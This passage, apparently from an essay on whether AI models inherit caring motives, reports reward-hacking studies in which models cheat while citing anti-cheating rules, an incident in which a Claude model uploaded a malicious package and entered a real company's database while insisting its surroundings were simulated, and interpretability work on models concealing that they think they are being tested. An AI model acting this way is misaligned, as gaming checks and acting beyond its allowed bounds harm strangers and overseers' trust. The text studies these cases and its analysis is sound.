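In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification. It adds that agents sometimes refer to an instruction not to cheat and then cheat anyway. CyberScoop reports that when AISI's testers challenged models about breaking the rules, fewer than half said it was wrong.

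So a model can be given the relevant rule, and even mention it, without the rule affecting its behavior. People also mention rules without acting on them, but we don't usually take that as a sign that they care about the rules.

### Ignoring signs that the victims were real

More direct evidence comes from cases where strangers could have been hurt. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them.

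In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. But one leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could have recognized real systems, Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the results as real for only about 1% of its actions.

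Anthropic then reran the model from chosen points with edited evidence. Just before committing to the upload, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, and stronger signs of reality raised that share to about 88%. It acted outside its assigned environment in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of the runs with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

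Claude Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real, although strangers could have been harmed if it was. Caring normally makes someone notice what might hurt people. A driver who feels a bump on a dark road will stop to look if she cares about whoever might be lying there, even though it was probably a branch. The possibility of harm seems to have had very little influence on the model.

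The models had excuses, since their task was to attack a computer system and their instructions said that no internet was available. A pilot in a flight simulator doesn't worry about the passengers, however realistic they look. Anthropic thinks that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to cover their tracks. But the pilot would presumably worry if he had good reason to think that the aeroplane was real. Good reason to think that the situation was real was not enough for Mythos 5, which needed an unmistakable statement.

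Reminding the model which systems were in bounds helped only briefly. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. A model with a standing concern for staying in bounds should not need reminding so often.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that it lacked permission. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training had reduced the biased reasoning. As with the cheating rates, conduct seems to depend heavily on what developers do after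 pre-training.

Human writing is full of people explaining away inconvenient evidence. Mythos 5 may have learned the habit there, just as an emulation might inherit its donor's cruelty. The incident doesn't count against the idea that models inherit motives from text, but it is a good reason not to assume that they inherit the best ones.

### Reading the mechanism directly

If researchers could read a model's motives from its activations, they would not need to infer them from its origin. Anthropic tried to do something like this for Mythos 5. One of its tools was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes activations in writing, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards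 both models for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

During testing of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the tool's descriptions can contain things that are not in the activations. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Although Anthropic had a complete copy of the model and could rerun it as often as it liked, it could not say with confidence what the model had believed.

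A full account of how such a model works is further off. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how different teams produced different maps of the concepts in the same AI. A feature researchers labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, as its members explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

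Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, instead of aiming mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms. Part of the reason is urgency, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less. Lindsey considers tools that translate activations into text promising, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

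Researchers can record every activation in a language model, change any value, and run the same conversation a thousand times with and without the change, so the difficulty is not a lack of access. No neuroscientist has ever had that kind of access to a human brain, but a running emulation would provide it.

An emulation, unlike a language model, would also have an original, so engineers could check it against its donor. They would know where to start looking, because anatomists can identify the cells of the preoptic area before anyone runs the program. For Claude, researchers label internal representations using a list of emotion words and stories that Claude itself wrote.

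This advantage is limited at present because neuroscientists understand the original brain so poorly. Nobody knows exactly what the preoptic area does in humans, and experiments on language models are much quicker and cheaper than experiments on brains. But the advantage would matter when a search found nothing. If the cells that support parental care in the donor did not fire in her emulation when a child cried, the engineers would know that they had left something out. If researchers found no comparable part in Claude, they could not tell whether Claude lacked concern or had it in a form they did not recognise.
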